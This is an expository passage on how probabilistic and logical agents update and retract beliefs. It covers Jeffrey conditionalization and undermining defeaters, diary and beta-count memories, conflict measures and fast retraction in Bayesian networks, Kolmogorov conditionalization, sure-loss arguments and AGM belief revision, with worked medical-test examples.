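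Trpin concludes that an agent in this position should not use Jeffrey's rule, but much of the problem comes from the input to the rule. Before the first inspection, Freya's credence that the characteristic is present is already 0.875, so lowering it to 0.7 treats the inspection as evidence against the characteristic, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Suppose instead that her instrument is correct 70% of the time, so that each reading of "present" has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. After 40 such readings, she would be 99.8% confident of strain B. An agent should not use an instrument's reliability as its own final credence.

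### Finding out that the light was deceptive

An agent may also learn that an observation was worthless without anyone telling it to reverse the update. Weisberg's 2009 objection is that Jeffrey's rule cannot handle this. Suppose the agent in the cloth example has credence 0.30 that the cloth is green and 0.70 that it is not. It also has credence 0.10 that the light is deceptive, meaning that cloth of any colour is equally likely to look green in it. The argument has four steps.

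1. Before the look, the light and the colour are independent, so P(deceptive given green) and P(deceptive given not green) are both 0.10.
2. The look moves the credence in green to 0.70. Rigidity leaves both conditional credences at 0.10.
3. By the law of total probability, Q(deceptive) = 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.10.
4. By the ratio formula, Q(green given deceptive) = (0.70 × 0.10) / 0.10 = 0.70.

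If the agent then learns that the light was deceptive, its credence in green stays at 0.70. It should fall back to 0.30, because in that light the look carried no information about the colour. The fact that the light was deceptive is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the look's support for green without supporting any other colour.

Applying a likelihood ratio to the colour alone doesn't help, because the agent applies the look's ratio of 5.4 in favour of green to every possibility in which the cloth is green, whatever the light. Someone who knows that the look was worthless can supply the inverse ratio and restore the probability of green to 0.30. But the agent won't make that correction just by conditioning on the light having been deceptive.

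Konek's *The Art of Learning* gives a more everyday case. Someone's left arm starts to tingle, and they worry that they are having a heart attack. A stranger then points out that they have been leaning on their left elbow for an hour. Leaning on an elbow had no bearing on heart attacks before the tingling, but now learning of it should calm them, since it offers another explanation for the tingling. Konek argues that almost every experience creates a new defeater like this one, so that rigidity plausibly never holds. If so, Jeffrey's rule almost never applies by Jeffrey's own criterion.

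### Including the light in the update

Several defenders reply that Weisberg applies the rule to the wrong partition. Wagner (2011) argues in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* that rigidity clearly fails for the partition Weisberg uses, and that the rule allows later defeaters when the agent uses an appropriate one. Lange (2024) likewise says in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining* that the agent must use a partition that captures the direct impact of its evidence.

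Miller (2019), in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, explains how to build one. The agent shifts its credences in combinations of the observation and the possible defeater. Jeffrey had already suggested using such combinations for experiences that affect several propositions at once. The last column below shows suitable values for the cloth. They are roughly what the agent would get if green cloth looked green 95% of the time and other cloth 10% of the time in normal light, and any cloth looked green 80% of the time in deceptive light.

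| Possibility | Before the look | Shifting the colour alone | Shifting colour and light together |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, deceptive light | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| green, normal light | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| not green, deceptive light | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| not green, normal light | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Credence in green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Credence in green, given deceptive light | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

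Both updates bring the credence in green to 0.70. In the last column, learning that the light was deceptive returns it to 0.30, as it should. Looking at the cloth also raised the credence in deceptive light from 0.10 to 0.20, which is reasonable because a cloth is more likely to look green in that light.

So Jeffrey's rule is consistent with undermining. But Miller admits that this defence has a drawback. The connection between light and colour is now part of the input, so most of what is interesting about the defeat happens before the rule applies. The agent also has to think of the defeater in advance, because a coarse partition will miss it. A fine partition leaves most of the reasoning to whoever supplies the numbers. With ten possible defeaters, each present or absent, they must assign values to 2,048 combinations. Jeffrey noted that rigidity holds automatically for the finest possible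 partition, but that using it is "simply to start over from scratch".

Other defenders limit what the rule has to do. Miller argued in an earlier paper that conditioning is only one part of learning from perception, and that the other part can create new dependences between propositions. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) proposes updating particular propositions instead of all the agent's credences, since rigidity may hold for only some propositions. It adds that this makes the problems of order and of where the inputs come from more pressing. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, rejects the objection entirely, both for Jeffrey's rule and for two rival theories of uncertain belief that Weisberg also criticised. Park, in *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes*, argues on grounds of accuracy that the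 update should at least be rigid in some cases of partial learning.

### Rules that are not rigid

Gallow accepts Weisberg's objection and replaces the rule. The agent lists its background theories, such as "the light is normal" and "the light is deceptive", and works out what it would have learned if each were true. It conditions on each theory together with the matching evidence, then averages the results, weighted by its credences in the theories. Here the agent learned that the cloth is green if the light was normal, and nothing about the colour if the light was deceptive. The new credence in green is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.93, and it drops to 0.30 if the agent learns that the light was deceptive.

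Miller objects that an agent using this rule can never learn anything about its background theories from the look of the cloth, so its credence in deceptive light stays at 0.10. Gallow's second version of the rule adjusts each theory's weight according to how well that theory predicted the evidence. Miller also argues that Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's and is rigid. Another difficulty is that Gallow's agent becomes certain that if the light was normal, the cloth is green. If the light was normal and the agent misjudged the colour, it cannot take the observation back by conditioning on anything to which it gives a positive probability.

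Konek's alternative rule makes the effect of an experience depend explicitly on the agent's background beliefs, using the agent's estimates of objective chances. Konek shows that the rule is equivalent to a restricted form of superconditioning, the method from the last section that represents a change of credence as conditioning in a larger space. The defence of the rule is that, for any agent that breaks it, some way of following it has higher expected accuracy under every possible set of objective chances.

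Yablo uses the most recent alternative, "active conditioning", to explain why, in the earlier coin example, seeing a coin land heads makes two heads more likely than reading the sign does. One coin is Al's and the other is Betty's. An observer who sees one of them land heads without knowing whose it is gives each coin a probability of 1/2 of being the one seen. Al's coin landed heads if it was the one seen (probability 1/2) or if it was unseen and also landed heads (probability 1/4), so the probability that it landed heads is 3/4. The same is true of Betty's coin. Since at least one coin landed heads, the probability that both did is 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2.

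Ordinary conditioning would give 1/3 here as well, because it is rigid. Under Yablo's rule, the observer spreads its credence over what the event of learning might have put in view, then averages the old conditional credences using those weights:

Q(H) is the sum, over each X that the event might have presented, of Q(the event presented exactly X) × P(H given that the event presented exactly X).

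This has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, but the partition concerns the observation instead of the coins. On this approach an observer by candlelight would be 70% confident of seeing green cloth, not just 70% confident that the cloth is green. Yablo does not discuss deceptive lighting, but the approach should help with it. The agent can know in advance that an observer in a light that makes everything look green is probably not picking up the cloth's real colour. Learning that it was in such a light would then lower its confidence that it saw green cloth, and therefore its confidence that the cloth is green.

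A Bayesian could reply that the observer should condition on a full description of how the news arrived. Yablo thinks this description would be bafflingly complex, and that nobody could say in advance what it would imply. This objection is fair for people but, like Rescorla's in the last section, weaker for a machine that logs its inputs. Even with active conditioning, the observer's credence in "At least one landed heads" goes to 1, so if the observer mistook a tail for a head, the error is permanent.

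### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey says that conditioning is right when the agent becomes certain of a proposition and its credences conditional on that proposition stay the same. His own rule is right when the update is rigid on some partition, meaning that the agent's credences conditional on each member of the partition stay the same. When neither condition holds, neither rule is justified. Jeffrey therefore did not intend his rule to replace conditioning as the universal way to learn, and he called this outlook radical probabilism. Richard Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* adds a rule for experiences that directly change a conditional credence, such as the probability of disease given a positive result.

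A radical probabilist has constraints on how its credences fit together instead of one fixed rule for updating them. At any one time, the credences must satisfy the probability axioms. If the agent already knows how it would respond to each possible input, it should use ordinary conditioning for inputs it becomes certain of and Jeffrey's rule for the others. If it doesn't know, many changes are allowed. For example, an agent may lose confidence in a model because the data look surprising, even if it has no better model to switch to. It may also change its mind about a mathematical problem after thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

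The remaining constraints come from betting. If someone can predict that the agent's credence in a proposition will rise, they can buy a bet on it from the agent now and sell it back later at a higher price. The agent's credence today should therefore equal its expectation of tomorrow's credence, and its credence cannot swing back and forth forever. But the agent need not trust every future change. If it expects someone to tamper with its memory, it has no reason to adopt the resulting credences in advance. The probability axioms don't determine which ways of changing its mind are sound, so the agent has to judge that itself.

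Even with this freedom, the agent can't lower a credence of 1. A radical probabilist may not raise a credence from 0 to a positive value, since at 0 the agent would have given away bets on the proposition for nothing. The approach protects against false observations mainly because the agent seldom becomes certain of them. Lowering a credence of 1 takes a different kind of rule, such as the Kolmogorov conditionalization that Rescorla defends.

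Critics also complain that Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain where its inputs come from, such as why the candlelit look should move the probability of green to 0.70 and not to 0.40 or 0.95. *Conditionalization* notes that without some account of evidence, only the probability axioms constrain the inputs. The rule then looks more like a description of how an agent stays consistent over time than a requirement on learning. David Christensen, whose objection Konek discusses, thinks this leaves out an important part of what justifies a belief. Jeffrey accepted the omission because he did not think a theory of probability should try to replace skills like a pathologist's ability to judge a slide, which takes years of training.

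Defenders can also point out that ordinary conditioning, too, takes its observations from outside and doesn't say which ones to accept. But a number such as 0.9 leaves more to explain than a bare observation does, because someone has to judge how reliable the source is. An engineer may therefore prefer the last section's approach of recording the message as certain and modelling its source. Radical probabilists reply that this separates sensing from thinking too sharply, since errors can also occur inside the system. But they have not shown how to build a machine without such a separation, because some part of it must still turn signals into likelihood ratios.

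The choice of format also affects what a poisoned observation can do. An attacker who plants a Jeffrey shift can override everything the agent has learned about a proposition with a single input of 0.999, though one later shift from an honest source can override the planted one. A planted likelihood ratio adds to the earlier evidence instead of replacing it, but the agent needs enough opposing evidence to outweigh it. A planted ratio of a million in favour of "positive" raises the agent's credence to 0.99999. The agent then needs three independent reports of "negative" from sources as reliable as the 98% nurse to bring that credence below one half.

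## Restoring earlier credences after an error

An agent that uses likelihood ratios can take back a report by dividing out its ratio. An agent that has conditioned on "positive" instead needs either a record of its earlier credences or a rule for conditioning on something to which it gives credence zero. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out both, but it is harder to say when the agent should use them.

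### Three kinds of memory

Skyrms's *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory* (1983) considers an agent that conditions on something, decides that this was an error and wants to "deconditionalize". It compares three ways of keeping the information the agent would need to do so.

One way to make earlier credences recoverable is to store them alongside the new ones, an idea that Skyrms credits to Bill Tait. After the nurse's report, the agent's entry for the disease is the pair (0.025, 19/58), which holds its credences before and after the report. After a negative second test, the agent stores that pair with its new credence, so the entry becomes ((0.025, 19/58), 1/40). This method preserves every earlier credence, but the entry for every proposition grows with every observation.

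Another method is to stop just short of certainty. On hearing "positive", the agent gives it a credence of 0.999999 and spreads the remaining millionth over the possibilities in which the result is negative, in proportion to their earlier credences. This is a Jeffrey shift, so the credence in disease given a negative result is still 1/742, and the agent can condition on "negative" when the nurse corrects herself. Skyrms calls this a "cheap, dirty, short-term memory". The agent can't easily tell these tiny credences from ones that are small for good reason, and they soon become too small to store. If 55 independent observations each leave a millionth, the possibility that all of them are false has a credence of 10^-330, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. Infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, would solve both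 problems in theory, but not in any machine that could be built.

The third way is to store the agent's original credences unchanged, along with a list of everything it has observed. When the agent needs a credence, it conditions the original ones on the whole list. To take back an observation, it deletes the entry and recalculates.

| Entries in the diary | Credence in disease |
|---|---|
| none | 0.025 |
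| first test positive | 19/58 |
| first test positive, second test negative | 1/40 |
| second test negative | 1/742 |
| first test negative, second test negative | 1/14,080 |

Deleting "first test positive" moves the agent from the third row to the fourth, where it would be if it had never heard from the nurse. If she then gives the correct result, the agent moves to the last row.

Recalculating also repairs the agent's other beliefs, such as how reliable it thinks the records office is. The fact agent that saw three printed copies reading "negative" became 99.9% confident that the office was unreliable. If it kept a diary and now deletes "positive" from it, that figure falls to 0.14%, and its credence in disease falls from 0.33 to 0.0014. When the office then prints "positive" for a second patient, the agent's credence that this patient's test was positive rises from 0.0725 to 0.88. Without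 the deletion, it would have risen only to 0.0726.

The diary grows with the agent's experience, although Skyrms thinks this storage problem is no worse than with the other two methods. The agent also depends on its original credences for as long as it runs, so they need to be good. Finally, anyone who can delete false entries can also delete true ones.

### Subtracting from a running total

An agent can sometimes keep two numbers instead of a whole diary of observations. Skyrms gives the example of a coin with an unknown chance w of landing heads. The agent's credences about w start as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has density proportional to w^(a−1) × (1−w)^(b−1) and mean a/(a + b). After y heads in x tosses, the distribution becomes Beta(a + y, b + x − y). The agent can forget the order of the tosses, because conditioning on the totals x and y gives the same result as conditioning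 on the full sequence. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

Suppose an agent wants to estimate how often a treatment works. It starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. After hearing of 8 successes and 2 failures, it moves to Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75. It then learns that someone fabricated two of the successes. It subtracts them and gets Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.70, as if it had started again with 6 successes and 2 failures.

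The agent has to know what the fabrications replaced. Subtraction is right if the two patients never existed, but if they were real patients whose treatment failed, the agent should move to Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 0.58. If the agent learns only that a certain clinic made up its data, it also needs a subtotal for that clinic, because the overall totals don't show how much to subtract.

Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, used this kind of counting in CHILD, a demonstration program for diagnosing heart disease in newborn babies at Great Ormond Street Hospital. They treated an expert's opinions as imaginary past cases. For babies who had suffered birth asphyxia, the expert's opinion counted as 4.25 cases, of which 0.85 were persistent foetal circulation. The hospital's records added 31 real cases, 19 of them with that condition, which brings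 its estimated probability to about 56%. Anyone who later distrusted the expert could subtract the imaginary cases, leaving 19 out of 31, or 61%. The counting is this simple only when the records include both a finding and everything that directly influences it.

*Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (2026) describes a robot that stores two beta counts for each property of each thing on its map, along with a log of how much each piece of evidence added to them. To retract a piece of evidence, the robot recalculates the counts without that contribution, which is exact for ordinary updates. If the evidence had overturned an earlier belief with the help of corroboration, the robot also removes the corroborating evidence that depended on it. To save space, it merges log entries beyond a certain age into a single total and can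 then no longer retract them individually.

### Finding the entry to delete

An agent can look for false entries by asking how probable each observation is given all the others. Take the report agent, whose diary says that the nurse said "positive" and that three printed copies read "negative". With the nurse's report set aside, the copies give a credence of 0.0001 in a positive result. The probability that she would say "positive" is therefore:

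0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999 = 0.02.

If the agent sets aside one of the copies instead, the nurse's report and the other two copies give a probability of 0.98 that this copy would read "negative". So the nurse's report doesn't fit the other evidence. A fact agent with a diary can run the same test. The diary's entry "positive" has a probability of 0.0001 given the copies, even though the agent's current credence in it is 1.

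Spiegelhalter and colleagues built this test into CHILD as "conditional monitors". Each observation receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of its probability given the rest of the evidence on the case. They compared the total penalty over many babies with the expected total calculated from the model. A single high penalty is weak evidence of an error, because rare events do occur. For example, the second baby with birth asphyxia in their records had a disease to which the program had given a probability of about 0.04, but this was no reason to doubt the diagnosis. High penalties over many cases may also mean that the model is wrong and the observations are right, and the monitors were mainly a way to find badly modelled parts of the network.

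It helps to compare an observation's probability given the others with its probability on its own. The nurse's "positive" falls from 0.09 to 0.02, while each copy's "negative" rises from 0.91 to 0.98. *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (2013) turns this idea into a single measure for a whole set of findings:

conf = log of [P(first finding) × P(second finding) × ... / P(all the findings together)].

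Findings that fit together should be more probable jointly than they would be if they were independent, which makes the measure negative. A positive value suggests a conflict. With natural logarithms, the example gives:

| Findings | Conflict measure |
|---|---|
| nurse's report and three copies | 1.34 |
| nurse's report and two copies | 1.41 |
| three copies without the nurse's report | −0.15 |

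Removing the nurse's report ends the conflict, while removing a copy does not. But the method depends on several findings agreeing. If there had been only one copy, it and the nurse's report would each have made the other less probable by the same factor of 4.2, and the measure would not have distinguished them. An attacker can exploit this dependence by planting three forged copies, which would make an honest nurse look like the source of the error.

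Testing every entry by repeating the full calculation without it takes one calculation per entry. In 1992, Robert Cowell and Philip Dawid published a shortcut called fast retraction for programs that use Bayesian networks, which break a large set of credences into small linked tables. Each finding multiplies the cells of a table by a list of numbers. For example, the finding "positive" multiplies the cells in which the result is positive by 1 and the others by 0. An ordinary program overwrites the old table with the products, so it cannot recover the values that became 0. With fast retraction, the program stores each finding's multipliers separately and calculates the credences without a finding by multiplying everything else together.

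Jensen (2013) reports in *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* that zeros could still spoil the result, because the underlying program overwrote its tables as it passed information between them. Jensen's method leaves the original tables unchanged, needs at most twice the memory, and very seldom takes more than twice the time. The program can also change a finding instead of removing it. If it replaces the multipliers for "positive" with those for "negative", the credence in disease goes directly from 19/58 to 1/742. In most such systems, retracting evidence takes more work than adding it, because the program has to reset some of its tables. *A Standard Approach for Optimizing Belief Network Inference using Query DAGs* (2013) makes the difference minor by converting the network into an arithmetic expression in which a single procedure handles both.

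Jensen also proposes measuring how much a conclusion depends on each finding. Without the nurse's report, the report agent's credence in disease would fall from 0.0030 to 0.0014. The credence would more than halve, but this may not matter to a doctor who would send the patient home at either figure. An agent that can check only a few entries could start with those that fit badly and whose removal would change a decision.

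### Conditioning on something with no credence

Rescorla's method deletes nothing and instead treats conditional credences as a separate part of the agent's state, following the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The agent can therefore have a credence conditional on something with probability 0, which the ratio formula cannot give. For a given question, the agent has a full set of credences conditional on each possible answer, including answers it currently rules out. Each set must obey the probability axioms. The sets must also obey the law of total probability, so averaging them by the agent's credences in the answers gives its current credences. Updating with these sets is called Kolmogorov conditionalization.

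In the medical case, the question is whether the test was positive.

1. Before any result, the agent's credence in disease is 0.025. Its conditional credences are 19/58 for a positive result and 1/742 for a negative one.
2. The agent becomes certain of "positive". Its credence in disease moves to 19/58, and it keeps both conditional credences.
3. The agent becomes certain of "negative". Its credence in "positive" drops from 1 to 0, and the stored conditional credence takes disease to 1/742.

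The law of total probability alone would not preserve the figure of 1/742 once "negative" has credence 0. Rescorla therefore extends Jeffrey's rigidity requirement to answers that now have credence 0. If the agent's credences change only because it has become certain of an answer, its credences conditional on every possible answer should stay the same.

The method also handles measurements on a continuous scale. Rescorla imagines a scientist, Jane, who studies two quantities, X and Y, that lie between 0 and 1. If X is at most one half, Y is equally likely to be anywhere in its range. If X is larger, Y is three times as likely to be in the lower half as in the upper half. Suppose Jane misreads X as 0.3, so her credence that Y is in the lower half is 1/2. When she sees that X was really 0.8, that credence rises to 3/4. A diary of the kind Skyrms describes would also have to store her conditional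 credences, because every exact value of X had probability 0 from the start.

An agent can also lose a certainty without having observed anything false. In another of Rescorla's examples, a rabid dog bites Pierre in nineteenth-century Paris. Pierre gives no credence to the existence of a vaccine, so he becomes certain that he will soon die. A week later he receives Louis Pasteur's new vaccine. He remains certain that he has rabies, but his credence in dying falls from 1 to 1/2, because that was already his conditional credence in dying if he had rabies and received an effective vaccine.

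Rescorla objects that Skyrms's diary stores more than necessary, since the agent needs only its conditional credences to replace one answer with another. Storing only those credences may save little space in a computer. Twenty yes-or-no tests have more than a million combinations of results, so a program would normally calculate the credences for the relevant combination from its original model instead of storing them all.

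The conditional credences are also not enough if the nurse says that she misread the form and doesn't know the result. The agent should then go back to a credence of 0.0725 in "positive". A diary contains that number, but the conditional credences do not. Once the agent has it, they do the rest:

0.0725 × 19/58 + 0.9275 × 1/742 = 0.025.

Rescorla accepts that his method does not fully explain this kind of return to an earlier credence, because he simply assumes that it happens. He makes the same complaint about Skyrms, whose agent deletes an entry for reasons that the model does not include.

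### Unlikely evidence and unreliable sources

Kolmogorov conditionalization removes a false certainty only when the agent becomes certain of an incompatible answer, so merely improbable evidence cannot remove it. Rescorla therefore thinks the person in Timothy Williamson's example should stay certain of having put a black ball in the bag, even after 10,000 red draws. Williamson thinks a proposition can have probability 1 because it is part of someone's evidence, and can later lose that status because of new evidence that had a positive probability. Rescorla points out that this view requires giving up the principle that agents should respond to new evidence by conditioning on it. He sees no need for so large a change and accepts that his own framework cannot represent what Williamson describes.

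The example depends on the difference between certainty and very high confidence. Someone with a one-in-a-million doubt about the black ball would need only 20 red draws in a row to bring their credence down to about one half, while someone with no doubt, like the fact agent, would stay at 1 for ever. The printed copies had a positive probability, so even under Kolmogorov conditionalization the fact agent would keep blaming the records office. Something would have to make it certain of "negative", and the method does not specify what should.

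Rescorla describes a case his framework cannot handle. Jane's laboratory assistant tells her the result of an experiment, and she becomes certain of it. She then learns that the assistant is a pathological liar. She should become less confident of the result, but she hasn't learned a different one. The framework covers an agent that replaces one answer with another, or that adds detail while keeping its earlier answer, and Jane does neither. If she uses ordinary conditioning, she will conclude that the liar told her the truth this time.

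Real corrections are often like this, since it is easier to find out that a source is bad than to find out what it should have said. The right response also depends on how the source goes wrong. If the agent learns that the nurse's reports are unrelated to the results, its credence in disease should return to 0.025. If it learns that she always says the opposite of the truth, it should infer from her "positive" that the result was negative, and its credence should be 1/742. An agent that just deletes "positive" from its diary ends up at 0.025 in both cases. The report agent can get both right by changing only its model of the nurse.

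CHILD works in a similar way. It has one variable for whether a baby's heart shows a certain kind of thickening and another for whether the referring doctor reports it by telephone. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give an expert's estimate that such reports miss 10% of cases and report thickening in 5% of babies without it. A report of thickening raises the probability of one heart defect from 22% to 64%. If the hospital found out that a particular doctor's reports were worthless, it could change those error rates for that doctor, and the probability would go back to 22%.

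Rescorla suggests dealing with the liar in his own framework by letting an agent become certain of the answer to one question and then of the answer to another, without requiring the second question to include the first. The mathematician Olav Kallenberg has studied repeated conditioning of this kind, but Rescorla leaves its use for such cases to future work.

Michael Titelbaum's 2013 book *Quitting Certainties* has a related difficulty. In Rescorla's account, Titelbaum generalises conditioning so that agents can lose some certainties. But if evidence makes an agent certain of a hypothesis and a defeater later removes that certainty, the model has to assume the certainty instead of deriving it from the evidence. Titelbaum admits that "nothing in the model is tracking" the influence of the evidence on the hypothesis. Rescorla replies that his framework does track it, since Pierre's initial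 credences explain both why he becomes certain of dying and why he later loses that certainty. This is an advantage in Pierre's case, but it doesn't help Jane with her assistant.

### The argument from sure-loss bets

Every method that removes a certainty departs from ordinary conditioning at some point. The best-known argument against such departures is that they let a bookie take the agent's money without risk. David Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller first published it.

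Suppose an agent plans to respond to a positive test by adopting a credence of 0.5 in disease, instead of 19/58. A bookie who knows this plan, but knows no more about the patient than the agent does, offers the agent two bets.

1. Before the result, the agent bets against the disease, on the understanding that the bet is off if the test is negative. It wins $32.76 if the patient is healthy and loses $67.24 if the patient has the disease. Its conditional credence of 19/58 makes this fair.
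2. If the test is positive, the agent pays $50 for a ticket that is worth $100 if the patient has the disease. Its new credence of 0.5 makes this fair too.

The agent loses $17.24 after a positive result, whether or not the patient has the disease, and no money changes hands after a negative one. It can therefore lose but never gain. If it planned a credence below 19/58, the bookie would take the other side of both bets.

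A similar strategy works against an agent that becomes certain and later retracts. While it is certain of "positive", it will give away a ticket that pays $100 if the result was negative, because it thinks the ticket is worthless. If it then returns to a credence of 0.0725 in "positive", it will pay $92.75 to get the ticket back. Refusing to retract would not protect it, because it would still owe $100 if the result was negative. The agent's mistake was to become certain on the word of a nurse who might be wrong. The report agent would have charged $20.70 for the same ticket.

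Gallow argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the case for conditioning also depends on what else the agent might have learned. That case assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. When two of them can be true together, a bookie can exploit even an agent that conditions.

In Gallow's example, a participant in an experiment is about to enter a room containing one object, which is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. We can suppose she gives each a credence of 1/3. If the room is lit, she will see the object's colour but not its shape. If it is dark, she will feel its shape. A truthful friend who has just been inside tells her that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical. Each is true of the green sphere and one other object, so conditioning on either raises her credence in a green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2. Beforehand,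 the bookie buys from her, for $33.33, a ticket that pays $100 if the object is a green sphere. Afterwards, the bookie sells it back to her for $50, so she loses $16.67 whichever she learns.

She can't avoid the problem by adopting the higher credence in advance. Conditioning takes her from 1/2 to 2/3, but if she starts at 2/3, it takes her to 4/5. If she kept adopting the higher credence in advance, she could become almost certain of a green sphere without entering the room.

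Suppose instead the friend had said that she would learn either that the object is green or that it is blue. These two possibilities form a partition, and she would be open to a sure loss if she did not condition on "green". Her prior credences and what she learns can be the same in both versions, yet she must respond differently in each to avoid a sure loss. Conditioning does not depend on what else she might have learned. Gallow concludes that the sure-loss argument cannot support conditioning as a general rule, because its central premise conflicts with the rule in cases like the first one.

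A defender can reply, in line with Schoenfield's rule, that the agent should condition on "I learned that it is green". If a green sphere is equally likely to be in a lit or a dark room, this leaves her credence in a green sphere at 1/3, and the bookie gains nothing. Gallow answers that people can't always tell what their evidence is. Someone whose memory has been altered may seem to remember an observation that never happened and have no sign that the memory is false. The defender's reply works better for a machine with a reliable log, as long as the log also records when no message has arrived, for example that the nurse has not withdrawn her report so far.

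Gallow does not reject conditioning. Other arguments for it rest on symmetry or accuracy, and several don't depend on any assumption about what else the agent might have learned. The sure-loss argument for Jeffrey's rule has the same weakness as the one for conditioning. If dim light or a brief touch makes the participant more confident, but not certain, of "green" or of "spherical", her credence in a green sphere still rises either way, and the bookie can use the same pair of bets.

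## Choosing which beliefs to give up

When Jane found out that her laboratory assistant was a liar, she needed to stop believing a result without having learned a different one. AGM revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, treats giving up a belief without replacing it as a basic operation. The theory doesn't use probabilities. An agent accepts a sentence, accepts its negation, or accepts neither. The theory grew partly out of work by Alchourrón and Makinson on how legal codes change.

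### Three operations

A belief set, written K, contains every sentence the agent accepts and everything that follows logically from them. No real agent could list all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes Isaac Levi's interpretation of K as what the agent is committed to believing, including consequences it has not worked out.

Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and all that follows from it, and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the result consistent. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two:

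K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

The agent first removes the negation of what it has learned from its set of beliefs K, and then adds what it has learned. Only the removal is difficult, because there are usually several ways to give up beliefs so that the rest no longer imply the removed sentence p. In the standard construction, the agent considers the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

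Huber's *Ranking Theory* lists eight postulates for revision. In the table, Cn(X) is everything that follows from X, ∈ means "is in", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The agent accepts whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | It accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It adds nothing beyond what its old beliefs and the new sentence imply. |
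| Preservation | If not-p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ p | If the new sentence is compatible with its old beliefs, it keeps them all. |
| Congruence | If p and q are equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | It contradicts itself only if the input does. |
| Conjunction 1 | K ∗ (p and q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together adds nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
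| Conjunction 2 | If not-q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p and q) | If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, nothing is lost either. |

### Which belief goes

Suppose the agent believes that the result was positive and that the hospital refers every patient with a positive result. It therefore believes that the hospital referred this patient, but then learns that the hospital did not. It can keep its belief in the positive result or in the referral rule, but not both, and the postulates do not determine which.

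A plausibility order settles the question. This is a ranking of possible worlds from most to least plausible, and the agent believes what holds in the top ones. When it learns something, it moves to the most plausible worlds in which the new sentence is true. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that revising in this way is equivalent to satisfying the eight postulates. Here are two agents with the same beliefs but different orders:

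| Plausibility | Agent that trusts the rule more | Agent that trusts the nurse more |
|---|---|---|
| highest | positive, referred | positive, referred |
| second | negative, not referred | positive, not referred |
| third | positive, not referred | negative, not referred |
| lowest | negative, referred | negative, referred |

After learning "not referred", the first agent gives up only "positive", and the second gives up only the rule. An agent that found the two middle possibilities equally plausible would give up both.

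Gärdenfors described the same choice using a ranking of sentences by entrenchment, or how reluctant the agent is to give each one up. He thought laws of nature should generally be more entrenched than single facts because they explain more. When an agent removes p, another belief q survives only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. To remove "referred", the agent therefore has to compare the referral rule with "positive or referred" rather than with "positive" itself.

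The reason is that "positive or referred" is false only if the result was negative and the hospital did not refer the patient, while the rule is false only if the result was positive and there was no referral. These are the two middle possibilities in the table. The agent might also doubt "positive" because the hospital could have referred a patient with a negative result for some other reason. This makes "positive" less entrenched, but it is irrelevant once the agent knows there was no referral.

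The theory does not specify where the ranking comes from. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that it gives little guidance on getting one from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is intractable in the worst case, so large systems have to approximate it. The lack of a ranking is a serious problem for a learner with unreliable sources, because the ranking has to replace the error rates that the report agent used.

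### What a removed belief leaves behind

The most disputed postulate of AGM contraction is Recovery, under which an agent that removes p and then adds it back regains all its earlier beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. The person later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the person must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, though the only evidence for them was the novel.

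This happens because the belief set still contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", which followed from the original beliefs. The novel therefore still influences the belief set, but the effect stays hidden until the right input arrives.

One remedy is to use a belief base, a finite list of the sentences that the agent holds independently of its other beliefs. If the base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", removing "she had a child" deletes both, and adding it back restores neither. Agents with the same belief set can also have different bases. Suppose one agent has "positive" and "referred" in its base, while another has "positive" and the referral rule. Both believe the same things about the patient, but if they learn that the result was negative, the first still believes "referred" and the second does not. Truth maintenance systems go further and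 store the reasons for each belief.

Avoiding Recovery without a base is harder. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's severe withdrawal does so, but it links unrelated beliefs. If someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without also losing the other.

### The newest input wins

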